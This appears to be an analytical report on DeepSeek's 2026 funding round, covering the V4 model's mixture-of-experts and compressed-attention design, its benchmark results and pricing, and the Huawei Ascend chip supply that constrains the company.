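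Investor demand accounted for the rest of the increase, according to people involved. The Information's source attributed the rise to $20 billion to interest aroused by the first discussions. An investor told the Shanghai Securities News in early May that investors were now chasing Liang to see whom he would choose, according to Exame, and others said that such interest had inevitably driven up the price. These people had reasons to talk up demand, since a seller wants rival bidders to feel hurried and an investor who has secured a place wants it to look valuable. But outsiders did pay the higher price, and most of them accepted restrictive terms to do so, which supports these accounts.

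DeepSeek also had more reason to bargain over its valuation as the round grew. In a $300 million raise, increasing the valuation from $20 billion to $45 billion reduces the stake sold from 1.5% to 0.7%, which hardly matters to a founder who owns most of the company. In a $7.4 billion raise, the same increase reduces the stake from 27% to 14%. At the original $10 billion valuation, DeepSeek would have had to sell more than 42% of itself to raise that much. The higher valuation made the large round acceptable to Liang.

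The share prices of listed rivals help explain how high the bidding could go, but they do not fit its timing. Zhipu and MiniMax were both worth less on 12 May than in late April, while DeepSeek's reported valuation had more than doubled. Zhipu's shares then rose sharply to a peak of HK$1,993 on 29 May, valuing the company at about $114 billion, but DeepSeek's pre-money valuation seems to have stayed near $45 billion. If the parties had been following the stock market closely, DeepSeek's valuation should have fallen in early May and risen sharply later in the month.

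The V4 model came out on 24 April, between the reports of $20 billion and $45 billion, so it could have contributed only to the second jump. Unnamed experts cited by Exame believed that it had greatly raised investors' opinion of the company. But Reuters reported that independent tests suggested V4 lagged behind the best models from some American and Chinese competitors. Investors had also been expecting the model for months. The release may have helped mainly by removing doubt about whether DeepSeek could still deliver, and it seems unlikely to have added $25 billion by itself.

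State interest is a weaker explanation for the rise. News that a state fund might lead the round appeared on the same day as the $45 billion valuation, so the reports do not show which came first. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint, the national AI fund eventually invested about $150 million, 2% of the total, after scaling down plans that had at one point included leading the round. The price did not fall when the fund reduced its role. The fund's early interest could have reassured private investors that Beijing approved of the deal, but that is conjecture.

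The most convincing explanation is that DeepSeek first offered the stake too cheaply and many investors competed for it, while Zhipu's value made $45 billion seem reasonable. DeepSeek's next fundraising attempt suggests that demand had not run out after the round closed. In July the company was seeking more money at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026). That was 37% above the post-money valuation of the June round, but it was an asking price, and DeepSeek suspended the deal later that month.

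### How reliable the reports were

Reports based on unnamed sources were fairly accurate about the money but less so about who would lead the round. On 8 May The Information reported both the 50 billion yuan figure and Liang's plan to invest the most. Reuters' article of 3 June correctly gave the size of the round and the contributions of Liang, Tencent and CATL, and the final valuation fell at the lower end of the range it gave. The state fund that the Financial Times and Reuters had described in early May as a possible lead investor ended with one of the smallest known stakes. Those reports may have been accurate at the time, since a fund can be in talks to lead and then fail to agree on terms.

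The number of articles reporting a figure is a poor measure of the evidence for it, because dozens of outlets can repeat what one person told one journalist, as with the $20 billion figure of 22 April. The same applies to the list of investors. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) gives the same amounts as Read, but it too relays earlier reports. The Wall Street Journal's own sources support the figures for Liang and the national AI fund, and Reuters reported those for Tencent and CATL before the round closed. The evidence for the 3 billion yuan each from JD.com, NetEase and IDG is weaker, since it all comes from The Information.

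Retelling also introduced mistakes. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* misreported Bloomberg's 70 billion yuan as the valuation DeepSeek wanted, and combined it with the old target of at least $300 million. Bloomberg's figure was the size of the round, but it is easy to confuse with the valuation reported in April because 70 billion yuan is about $10 billion. The Next Web had itself reported a valuation of $45 billion on 6 May, in *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. If the whole company had been worth 70 billion yuan after the investment, the 30 billion yuan that Liang and Tencent contributed would have bought 43% of it.

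It is less clear why Bloomberg's figure was 20 billion yuan higher than the final total. Crossing the River suggests that the terms were changing or that reports treated the founder's money differently. Adding Liang's 20 billion to 50 billion from outsiders would give exactly 70 billion, but the 50 billion total in June included his share.

Lazarus made a different mistake on 19 May, writing that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government. No deal had closed by then. On 3 June Reuters still described the national AI fund as in final talks, and The Information did not report the close until 15 June. Investors in the fund that Korrun joined had paid in their money by 17 June, but that investment was completed only on 15 July.

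Reporting mistakes continued after the round closed. Capacity's *DeepSeek eyes $74bn valuation in fresh funding round ahead of China IPO* (2026) put the June valuation at around 450 billion yuan, one day before Korrun's filing implied 351 billion. At Capacity's figure, the 2.9-billion-yuan fund would have received 0.64% of DeepSeek, rather than the 0.8265% that Korrun disclosed.

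## The DeepSeek V4 model, released during the talks

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the successor to V3, on 24 April 2026, two days after the report that its target valuation had doubled to more than $20 billion.

V4 comes in two versions, Pro and Flash, according to DeepSeek's V4 release note (2026). Both accept up to a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 English words, and DeepSeek published the weights of both.

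| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

V4 works only with text. DeepSeek put off training a model that also generates images mainly because it lacked computing power and cash, according to a 36Kr report translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). That conflicts with the Financial Times' sources, who saw no urgent need for capital.

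### How the model uses 3% of its parameters

V4-Pro passes each token through 61 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a second part that processes the result. In an ordinary model the second part is one large network. In V4-Pro it consists of 385 smaller networks called experts, and the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), describes how the model chooses among them:

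1. A small component called the router scores 384 of the experts for the current token.
2. The six experts with the highest scores process the token. The remaining expert, which the router does not score, processes every token.
3. The layer combines the seven results and passes them to the next layer, where another router makes a new choice.

The first three layers pick experts by a simpler, fixed rule that depends only on the token. Seven experts out of 385 is 1.8%, but 3.1% of the whole model is active because every token also uses the attention parts.

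This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may require any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. DeepSeek stores most of the parameters at four bits each, but V4-Pro still takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold. Flash takes up about 140 gigabytes.

### How it reads a million tokens

Long inputs take a lot of computation and memory because of attention. An ordinary attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work. The layer also stores numbers for each earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recalculating them. This cache grows with the text and takes up memory that could be used to serve other users.

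V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer that shorten the list of earlier tokens. Compressed Sparse Attention merges the stored entries of every four tokens into one. A fast "indexer" scores the merged entries, and the layer reads only the 1,024 with the highest scores (512 in Flash). Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the merged entries. Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

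For V4-Pro, a million tokens of input work out as follows.

| Layer | Entries stored | Entries read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed Sparse Attention | About 250,000 | About 1,150 |
| Heavily Compressed Attention | About 7,900 | About 7,900 |

The saving in computation is smaller than the last column suggests, because the indexer still scores all 250,000 merged entries, though it uses low-precision arithmetic, which takes less computation. Overall, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache of V3.2, the model DeepSeek released in December 2025. Because V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size, the same spare memory can hold about ten times as many long conversations. Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache.

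These percentages apply only to very long inputs. V4-Pro activates a third more parameters than V3.2, so it probably needs more computation per token for a short question. Compression also seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. In a test of finding details in a long text, V4-Pro's results were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens it scored 83.5, against 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

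DeepSeek kept working on the same problem after the round. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a model that accepts images and shares one cache among several layers. The model activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

### Test results at release

DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with American models that were about two months old. A week later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published its own test results. These included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in the same week as V4 (CAISI, 2026). The table shows a selection from both sets of results, with V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

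| Test | Tester | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | Best US model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | DeepSeek | 93.5% | 88.8% | 91.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | DeepSeek | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.8% (Opus 4.6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | DeepSeek | 67.9% | 65.4% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | DeepSeek | 57.9% | 46.2% | 75.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
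| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI | 74% | 79% | 81% (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | CAISI | 90% | 91% | 96% (GPT-5.5) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 44% | 60% | 78% (GPT-5.5) |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | CAISI | 46% | 63% | 79% (GPT-5.5) |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI | 32% | 46% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |

In its report, DeepSeek estimated from the reasoning tests that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, which placed V4 level with the original GPT-5, but also rated it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. To get a single figure, CAISI fitted a statistical model that treats each AI system as a student and each task as an exam question. Every 200 points on the resulting scale triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored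 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times V4's.

The two testers disagree mainly because they chose different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so there is no reason to think DeepSeek inflated its scores. But V4 did worst on tests that DeepSeek's report left out, and two of those, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, use unpublished questions. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and published questions can end up in training data. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in an American lead, but it settled on its tests before seeing the results. Its eight-month figure is the better guide to how V4 would handle unfamiliar work. By December 2026 the leading public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all far ahead of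 anything in this table.

V4's results were close to those of its Chinese rivals. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranked V4-Pro first among open-weight models on a test of office work, with 1,554 points to 1,535 for Zhipu's GLM-5.1, 1,514 for MiniMax's M2.7 and 1,484 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder software test, V4 scored three points below both GLM-5.1 and Kimi, according to DeepSeek's own figures. Trivium China, a research firm, wrote in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) that V4 had "landed flat" and doubted that it beat the best domestic models. Still, an investor who priced DeepSeek by comparison with Zhipu could reasonably treat their models as equals.

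Investors took V4 more seriously. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by more than 9% on the day of the release. Because so few of their shares are free to trade, it doesn't take many sellers to cause a fall of that size. DeepSeek's prices may have worried shareholders as much as its test scores.

### What V4 cost to use

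DeepSeek charges separately for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes. Input costs much less if the system has recently processed it and can fetch it from storage. At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI and Anthropic charged $30 and $25 for their best models and Moonshot charged $4 for Kimi, according to Gordon. Flash cost $0.28 per million.

The price of Pro then changed repeatedly. Within days DeepSeek offered a 75% discount until 5 May and cut the price of stored input by 90%, according to TechSoda's *DeepSeek推出 V4預覽版與大幅降價措施,同步面臨技術來源爭議*. It extended the discount to the end of May, and on 22 May it announced that the lower price would be permanent, according to Zhang Yushuo's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. On 13 August it released the finished version of V4-Pro and announced new prices to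 replace it from 16 August, with higher rates for busy hours (DeepSeek, 2026). Some rates rose by 1,100%, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

A single long task shows what these changes meant for a customer. Suppose a law firm sends 800,000 tokens of contracts, none of them already in storage, and the model writes 50,000 tokens, including its reasoning. At the late-April list price this costs

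0.8 × $1.74 + 0.05 × $3.48 = $1.57.

The other rows use the same calculation. The prices come from CAISI, The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The discounted input price is a quarter of the list price.

| Model and price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
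| V4-Pro, list price in late April | $1.74 | $3.48 | $1.57 |
| V4-Pro, after the 75% cut | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.39 |
| V4-Pro from 16 August, busy hours | $1.32 | $3.96 | $1.25 |
| V4-Pro from 16 August, other hours | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 | $5.25 |

V4-Pro cost about a third as much as Opus 4.7 at the list price and a thirteenth as much after the cut. But V4 writes a lot. Pro produced 190 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis's full set of tests. The run cost $1,071 at the list price, less than the $4,811 for Opus 4.7 but more than the $544 for GLM-5.1 and the $71 for DeepSeek's own V3.2. Output is a small part of the bill in the contract example, so even if V4 wrote three times as much as Opus, it would cost one-eleventh as much at the reduced price.

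Opus 4.7 is also a stronger model, so comparing prices with it flatters V4. CAISI instead chose GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and compared the cost of running each model on problems that both solved. At list prices, V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Reducing V4's costs by three-quarters would make it at least 65% cheaper on all seven, so most of its cost advantage over comparable models came from the discount.

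### Why V4 was late

On 9 January, two people with direct knowledge of DeepSeek's plans expected V4 within weeks, according to The Information's *DeepSeek To Release Next Flagship AI Model With Strong Coding Ability* (2026). DeepSeek released it fifteen weeks later.

One explanation for the delay is that DeepSeek had to rewrite its software for Chinese chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek had spent months doing so with Huawei and a second chip designer. After the release, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster gave the same reason and presented the delay as a strategic choice, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). State media had an obvious motive to describe it that way, but The Information, the source of the earlier report,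 did not.

The insiders cited by 36Kr, in ChinaTalk's translation, also described a serious training failure in mid-2025 and disagreements among staff about the direction of training. The technical report confirms that training was unstable, though it gives no dates. The model's error rate repeatedly jumped, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routers seemed to make worse. It limited the size of those values and, whenever a jump occurred, temporarily had the routers choose experts using slightly older parameters. Both measures worked, but DeepSeek says in the report that it doesn't fully understand why.

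The 2025 failure helps explain why V4 came sixteen months after V3. The software work better explains the slip from January to April, since people who knew DeepSeek's plans in January presumably already knew about the failure.

### What V4 could tell an investor

Some bidders knew a good deal about V4 before its release. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026), published a week before news of the talks broke, reported that Liang had told staff the model would come out in late April. It also reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of new chips to offer V4 through their cloud services. Two of those three companies were negotiating to invest by 22 April. The $20 billion valuation may therefore already have reflected an expectation that V4 would come out soon and find users.

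The release let bidders check V4's efficiency. Anyone with enough chips could download the weights and measure how much memory and time a long document took. Bidders could also roughly estimate what training cost. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. That makes the main run about three times as large as V3's. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, and with equally efficient hardware, it would have cost about $16 million. Successful runs of that size did not require a $7 billion round, but failed runs, experiments and the chips to serve customers could.

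V4's prices were much poorer evidence of what it cost to run, and an investor in May could not tell whether DeepSeek made or lost money at $0.87. Analysts cited by Zhang Yushuo attributed the 75% cut to V4's design and quoted the 27% figure for computation. But V4-Pro had the same design when DeepSeek launched it at four times the price, and the 27% holds only for inputs of a million tokens. DeepSeek blamed Pro's high launch price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected the price to fall once Huawei shipped more chips in the second half of the year, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters. Instead, the price fell before then and rose in the second half of the year. DeepSeek did not say whether better chip supply had made the cut possible, according to Digital Pakistan.

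The August price increase is better evidence of demand. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying it was changing prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Charging double in busy hours makes sense only if customers want more than the machines can supply at those times. DeepSeek's service failed for nearly twelve hours in late March, which may have been an early sign of this shortage, although an outage can have other causes.

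Demand for V4 also may not bring DeepSeek revenue, because the company released the model under the MIT licence, which lets any cloud company sell access without paying it. Alibaba and Tencent could earn money from V4 even without owning a share of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk argued that Liang had already lost staff and his lead over Chinese rivals by neglecting to build a business that earned revenue.

At 18 times annual revenue, the multiple Jefferies gave for Anthropic, a company valued at $45 billion would have annual sales of $2.5 billion. To earn that, DeepSeek would have to perform the contract task about 17 million times a day at the reduced price, or 4.4 million times a day at the list price.

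Sales grew after the release. If Sacra's estimate of $450 million in annualised revenue for July is right, that month alone brought in more than half of the $70 million The Information reported for January to July. Customers paid the reduced price throughout July, so the growth must have come from much heavier use. The further rise to $1 billion by September is harder to interpret because DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in between, which could account for most of the increase.

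## Huawei chips and what the new money could buy

DeepSeek intended to spend much of the June round on computing, but US export controls kept it from legally buying Nvidia's best chips. The main Chinese alternative was Huawei's Ascend line. Liang told investors in May that his procurement department would have done a great job if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) that year, according to a leaked transcript that Wu (2026) translated and annotated in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. That was about 17 times what DeepSeek had spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. The transcript is unconfirmed, but it is also the main source on what chips the company has.

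### What it takes to run V4 on Ascend

The weights DeepSeek publishes are just numbers, and a chip needs a small program, called a kernel, for each kind of calculation it does with them. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and for Huawei's Ascend chips with its equivalent, CANN. A CUDA kernel won't run on an Ascend chip, because the two companies' chips divide up work differently. An Nvidia chip runs thousands of small threads side by side, whereas an Ascend chip applies one instruction to a whole block of numbers. Engineers can port common operations such as matrix multiplication fairly easily, but often have to redesign unusual ones.

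V4 uses many unusual operations and, written in the ordinary way, would break down into hundreds of small ones, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek replaced most of these with larger combined kernels in TileLang, a programming language that hides much of the hardware's detail, which makes it easier to switch to another make of chip. The loss of speed is only 1% to 2%, according to minutes of the May meeting described by Zhang Yushuo in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek wrote TileLang itself, but the technical report describes the company as adopting it and cites a separate paper.

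The number format also matters, because a chip can calculate faster and hold more parameters if each number takes up fewer bits. V4's four-bit parameters use a format called FP4, and much of its other work uses an eight-bit format, FP8. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, handles both, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Its predecessor, the 910C, has no native FP8. A chip that lacks a format can convert the parameters to a larger one, but this takes more memory. Not counting memory for users' conversations, V4-Pro needs six chips with 144 gigabytes each at four bits, 12 at eight bits and 23 at 16 bits.

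The chips also have to exchange data quickly. In a group of 128, each could hold three of a layer's 384 routed experts. A token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its six experts, and the results have to travel back. DeepSeek divides the experts into small batches, so the chips can work on one batch while the data for the next is arriving. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

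The technical report also includes a formula for how fast the links have to be. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6*hd* operations and transfers 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers representing the token and *d* is the inner width of the expert. If a chip performs *C* operations a second and its links carry *B* bytes a second, it never has to wait for data as long as

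*C* / *B* ≤ 6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144.

An Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so it needs links of roughly 163 gigabytes a second. The version for training has links of 2,000 gigabytes a second, according to the iXBT report. Links between chips should therefore not slow down V4's expert layers on the 950, at least within one "supernode", a group of chips wired to work as a single machine.

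Supernodes are one of Huawei's strengths. In 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system that connects 384 of its 910C chips. Each chip was a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the system was faster overall than Nvidia's equivalent because it had about five times as many chips. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 can link up to 8,192 chips, 64 to a cabinet, according to the blog post *NPU CANN* (2026).

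At first, DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of its method for overlapping computation with data transfer. On 30 September it released programming libraries for Ascend chips and said it had worked with Huawei on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950s, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV Profit (*China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra*).

### Inference and training

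Inference is easier than training for Ascend chips. A small group of chips can serve a model on its own, and a failure interrupts only that group's users. Training requires working backwards through every layer to calculate how to change each parameter. The chips must store several extra numbers for each parameter, and thousands of chips must keep combining their results, so one fault can stop the whole run.

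*NPU CANN* describes the Atlas 950 as able to run for 30 hours without interruption. V3's main training took nearly two months. If 30 hours is typical, a run as long as V3's would stop about 40 times, and engineers would have to restart it from a saved state each time.

The most detailed account of training V4 on Ascend chips comes from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The institute's engineers trained the finished V4-Pro further on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources, using CloudMatrix machines with 910C chips. With openly available software, the chips used only 11.67% of their theoretical computing speed for the model's calculations. After the engineers rearranged how the chips shared the work and rewrote the slowest kernels, the figure rose to 34.22%, a gain equivalent to having nearly three times as many chips.

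Before these changes, the chips spent 52% of their working time on communication. The experts caused only about 8% of the total. Most of it came from combining partial results across chips and passing data between groups of chips that held different layers. V4's attention was also a poor fit for the hardware. Its kernels took about a quarter of the computing time, mostly moving data and looking up entries, while the chips' arithmetic units were largely idle.

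*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported in June on what appears to be the same project. According to the Shenzhen government, the project used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips. Post-training adapts a finished model, which is a much smaller task than training one from scratch. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were still struggling with training.

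The evidence on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4 is indirect. Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips. According to the iXBT report, DeepSeek had used Chinese chips mainly for inference, and V5 would be its first large model to start its training on Ascend chips. If so, V4's main training ran on other chips, almost certainly Nvidia's.

V5 may be different, because DeepSeek plans to train it on Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The plan is to use the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. Huawei also expected its new systems to be used more widely for training that year, according to NDTV Profit. When the June round closed, DeepSeek's investors had no example of a leading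 model trained from scratch on these chips. They had asked more about this at the May meeting than about anything else, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

### How the Ascend 950 compares with Nvidia's chips

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading a user's input, which takes a lot of computation, and the 950DT for training and writing output, which depend more on fast memory. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications and figures from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second.

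| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 (2022) | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit speed | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops | — | 13.5 petaflops |
| Eight-bit speed | 1 petaflop | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | 4.5 petaflops |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Assumed price | — | $20,000 | — | $40,000 |

Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. To generate each token, the chips running V4-Pro have to read its 49 billion active parameters, or about 24.5 gigabytes at four bits each. A single 950PR would take 15 milliseconds to read them all, a 950DT 6 and a B300 3. In practice several chips share the reading, and one reading can serve many users at once, but the ratios between the chips still apply. Huawei reserves the 950PR for input because its memory is slow.

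"Four Huawei cards equal one NVIDIA card," Liang says in the transcript, without naming the chips or the task. Elsewhere he estimates that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a version of the B300, or 200,000 Ascend 950s. That is the same ratio, so he probably meant these two chips.

Four to one is a reasonable summary of the B300's advantage over the 950DT. The B300 is 4.5 times as fast in eight-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek uses heavily in training, and 6.75 times as fast in four-bit arithmetic, but it has only twice the memory and bandwidth. Nvidia's advantage in real use is probably larger, because CANN is much less mature than CUDA and leaves more of the hardware idle. The improvement in Shenzhen shows how much difference better software can make.

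Liang's ratio is harder to reconcile with his remark that Huawei's 950 supernode can fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, four 950DTs cost $80,000, twice as much as the B300 they replace. The remark could hold for work limited by memory bandwidth, where two 950DTs match a B300 for the same $40,000. For it to hold for training, each 950DT would have to cost about $10,000. Electricity would add to the cost difference if four 950DTs use more power than one B300.

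### How many chips Huawei can make

In the transcript, Liang says production capacity is the only remaining problem with Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The limit on production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little HBM, so the estimate depends on where Huawei can get memory for each type of chip.

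| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can mass-produce |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Most of the growth comes from the 950PR, the least useful of these chips for training. The 950DT, the best suited to training, makes up about a fifth of the total, and Epoch AI did not expect it until the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI's estimate for the 240,000 chips with Chinese memory also assumes a version with 96 gigabytes rather than 144.

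Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s in computing speed. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. But forecasts of Chinese chip production have been wrong before. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to be able to make millions of chips in 2025, several times Epoch AI's later estimate, although it correctly predicted that memory would be the bottleneck in 2026.

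Liang thought the shortage might last through 2028 but probably not for five years. Huawei plans two more generations of chips, the Ascend 960 and 970. Epoch AI expects Chinese production of HBM to grow quickly, but estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company has to rely on Chinese HBM alone. Liang's view and Epoch AI's estimate are closer than they look, because Huawei could supply enough chips for DeepSeek's own models while still producing far less than Nvidia.

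### What 20 billion yuan would buy

Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT. Epoch AI's assumption of about $20,000, made in 2026, is a rough guide. At the exchange rate of the June round, 20 billion yuan is $2.96 billion, which would buy

$2.96 billion / $20,000 = 148,000 chips.

DeepSeek would also have to pay for servers, cables, cooling and buildings, so the table includes cases where chips take only part of the budget. The last three columns convert the result into B300s using memory bandwidth, Liang's ratio and peak four-bit speed, in that order.

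| Share of budget spent on chips | 950DTs bought | B300s at 2 to 1 | B300s at 4 to 1 | B300s at 6.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 148,000 | 74,000 | 37,000 | 21,900 |
| Two-thirds | 99,000 | 49,000 | 25,000 | 14,600 |
| Half | 74,000 | 37,000 | 18,500 | 11,000 |

Two-thirds of the money would buy DeepSeek chips equivalent to about 25,000 B300s, by Liang's ratio. The same amount would buy 49,000 B300s at $40,000 each if DeepSeek could purchase them freely.

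Even so, this would greatly expand DeepSeek's computing power. In May the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, according to Zhang Yushuo. H-series chips vary widely in speed, but if the figure refers to H100s, 99,000 new 950DTs would add about two and a half times that much computing power.

Huawei could hardly have supplied that many in 2026. An order for 99,000 would take almost a third of Huawei's 950DT output for the year, as estimated by Epoch AI. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's allocation was 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than the bigger internet companies received.

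### Whether chips or money held DeepSeek back

At $20,000 each, 16,000 chips would cost about 2.2 billion yuan. Adding half that amount for other equipment brings the total to 3.2 billion, less than a sixth of what Liang hoped to spend. High-Flyer's estimated 2025 revenue of about 5 billion yuan would have covered it. These figures support Liang on Huawei's chips in 2026, and more money alone would not have produced more of them.

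DeepSeek also had sources other than Huawei. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that the internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said he bought from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. Large Chinese technology firms were also getting restricted Nvidia hardware, increasingly buying B300s directly rather than through intermediaries, according to a June article summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Zhang Yushuo reports that most of DeepSeek's own hardware had arrived in the two months before the May meeting, so supply could improve quickly.

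Money matters more when an embargo makes chips scarce, because the price rises and buyers who can pay it still get some. Liang told investors he wanted as many chips as possible at "a reasonable price" and would not pay an extremely high one. His claim that chips were the constraint partly reflects his unwillingness to pay very high prices.

A large cash reserve could also help DeepSeek secure chips from Huawei. The 950DT was not due until months after the round closed, and a supplier short of memory has good reason to favour customers who can commit to large orders early. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* reported in the spring that DeepSeek expected demand for Ascend and other advanced chips to surge in the second half of 2026, and that this would increase its need for capital.

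DeepSeek may since have placed such an order. Megaobzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT* reported that the company had ordered 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference, all for one data centre in Mongolia. At $20,000 each they would cost 21.6 billion yuan, close to Liang's figure for the year. But the Russian site gives no source. The order would also take half the 950DT output that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, so Huawei would probably have to deliver much of it in 2027. The number is exactly ten times the allocation that ChinaTalk reported. In Chinese notation the two differ only by a decimal point, so one may be a misprint of the other.

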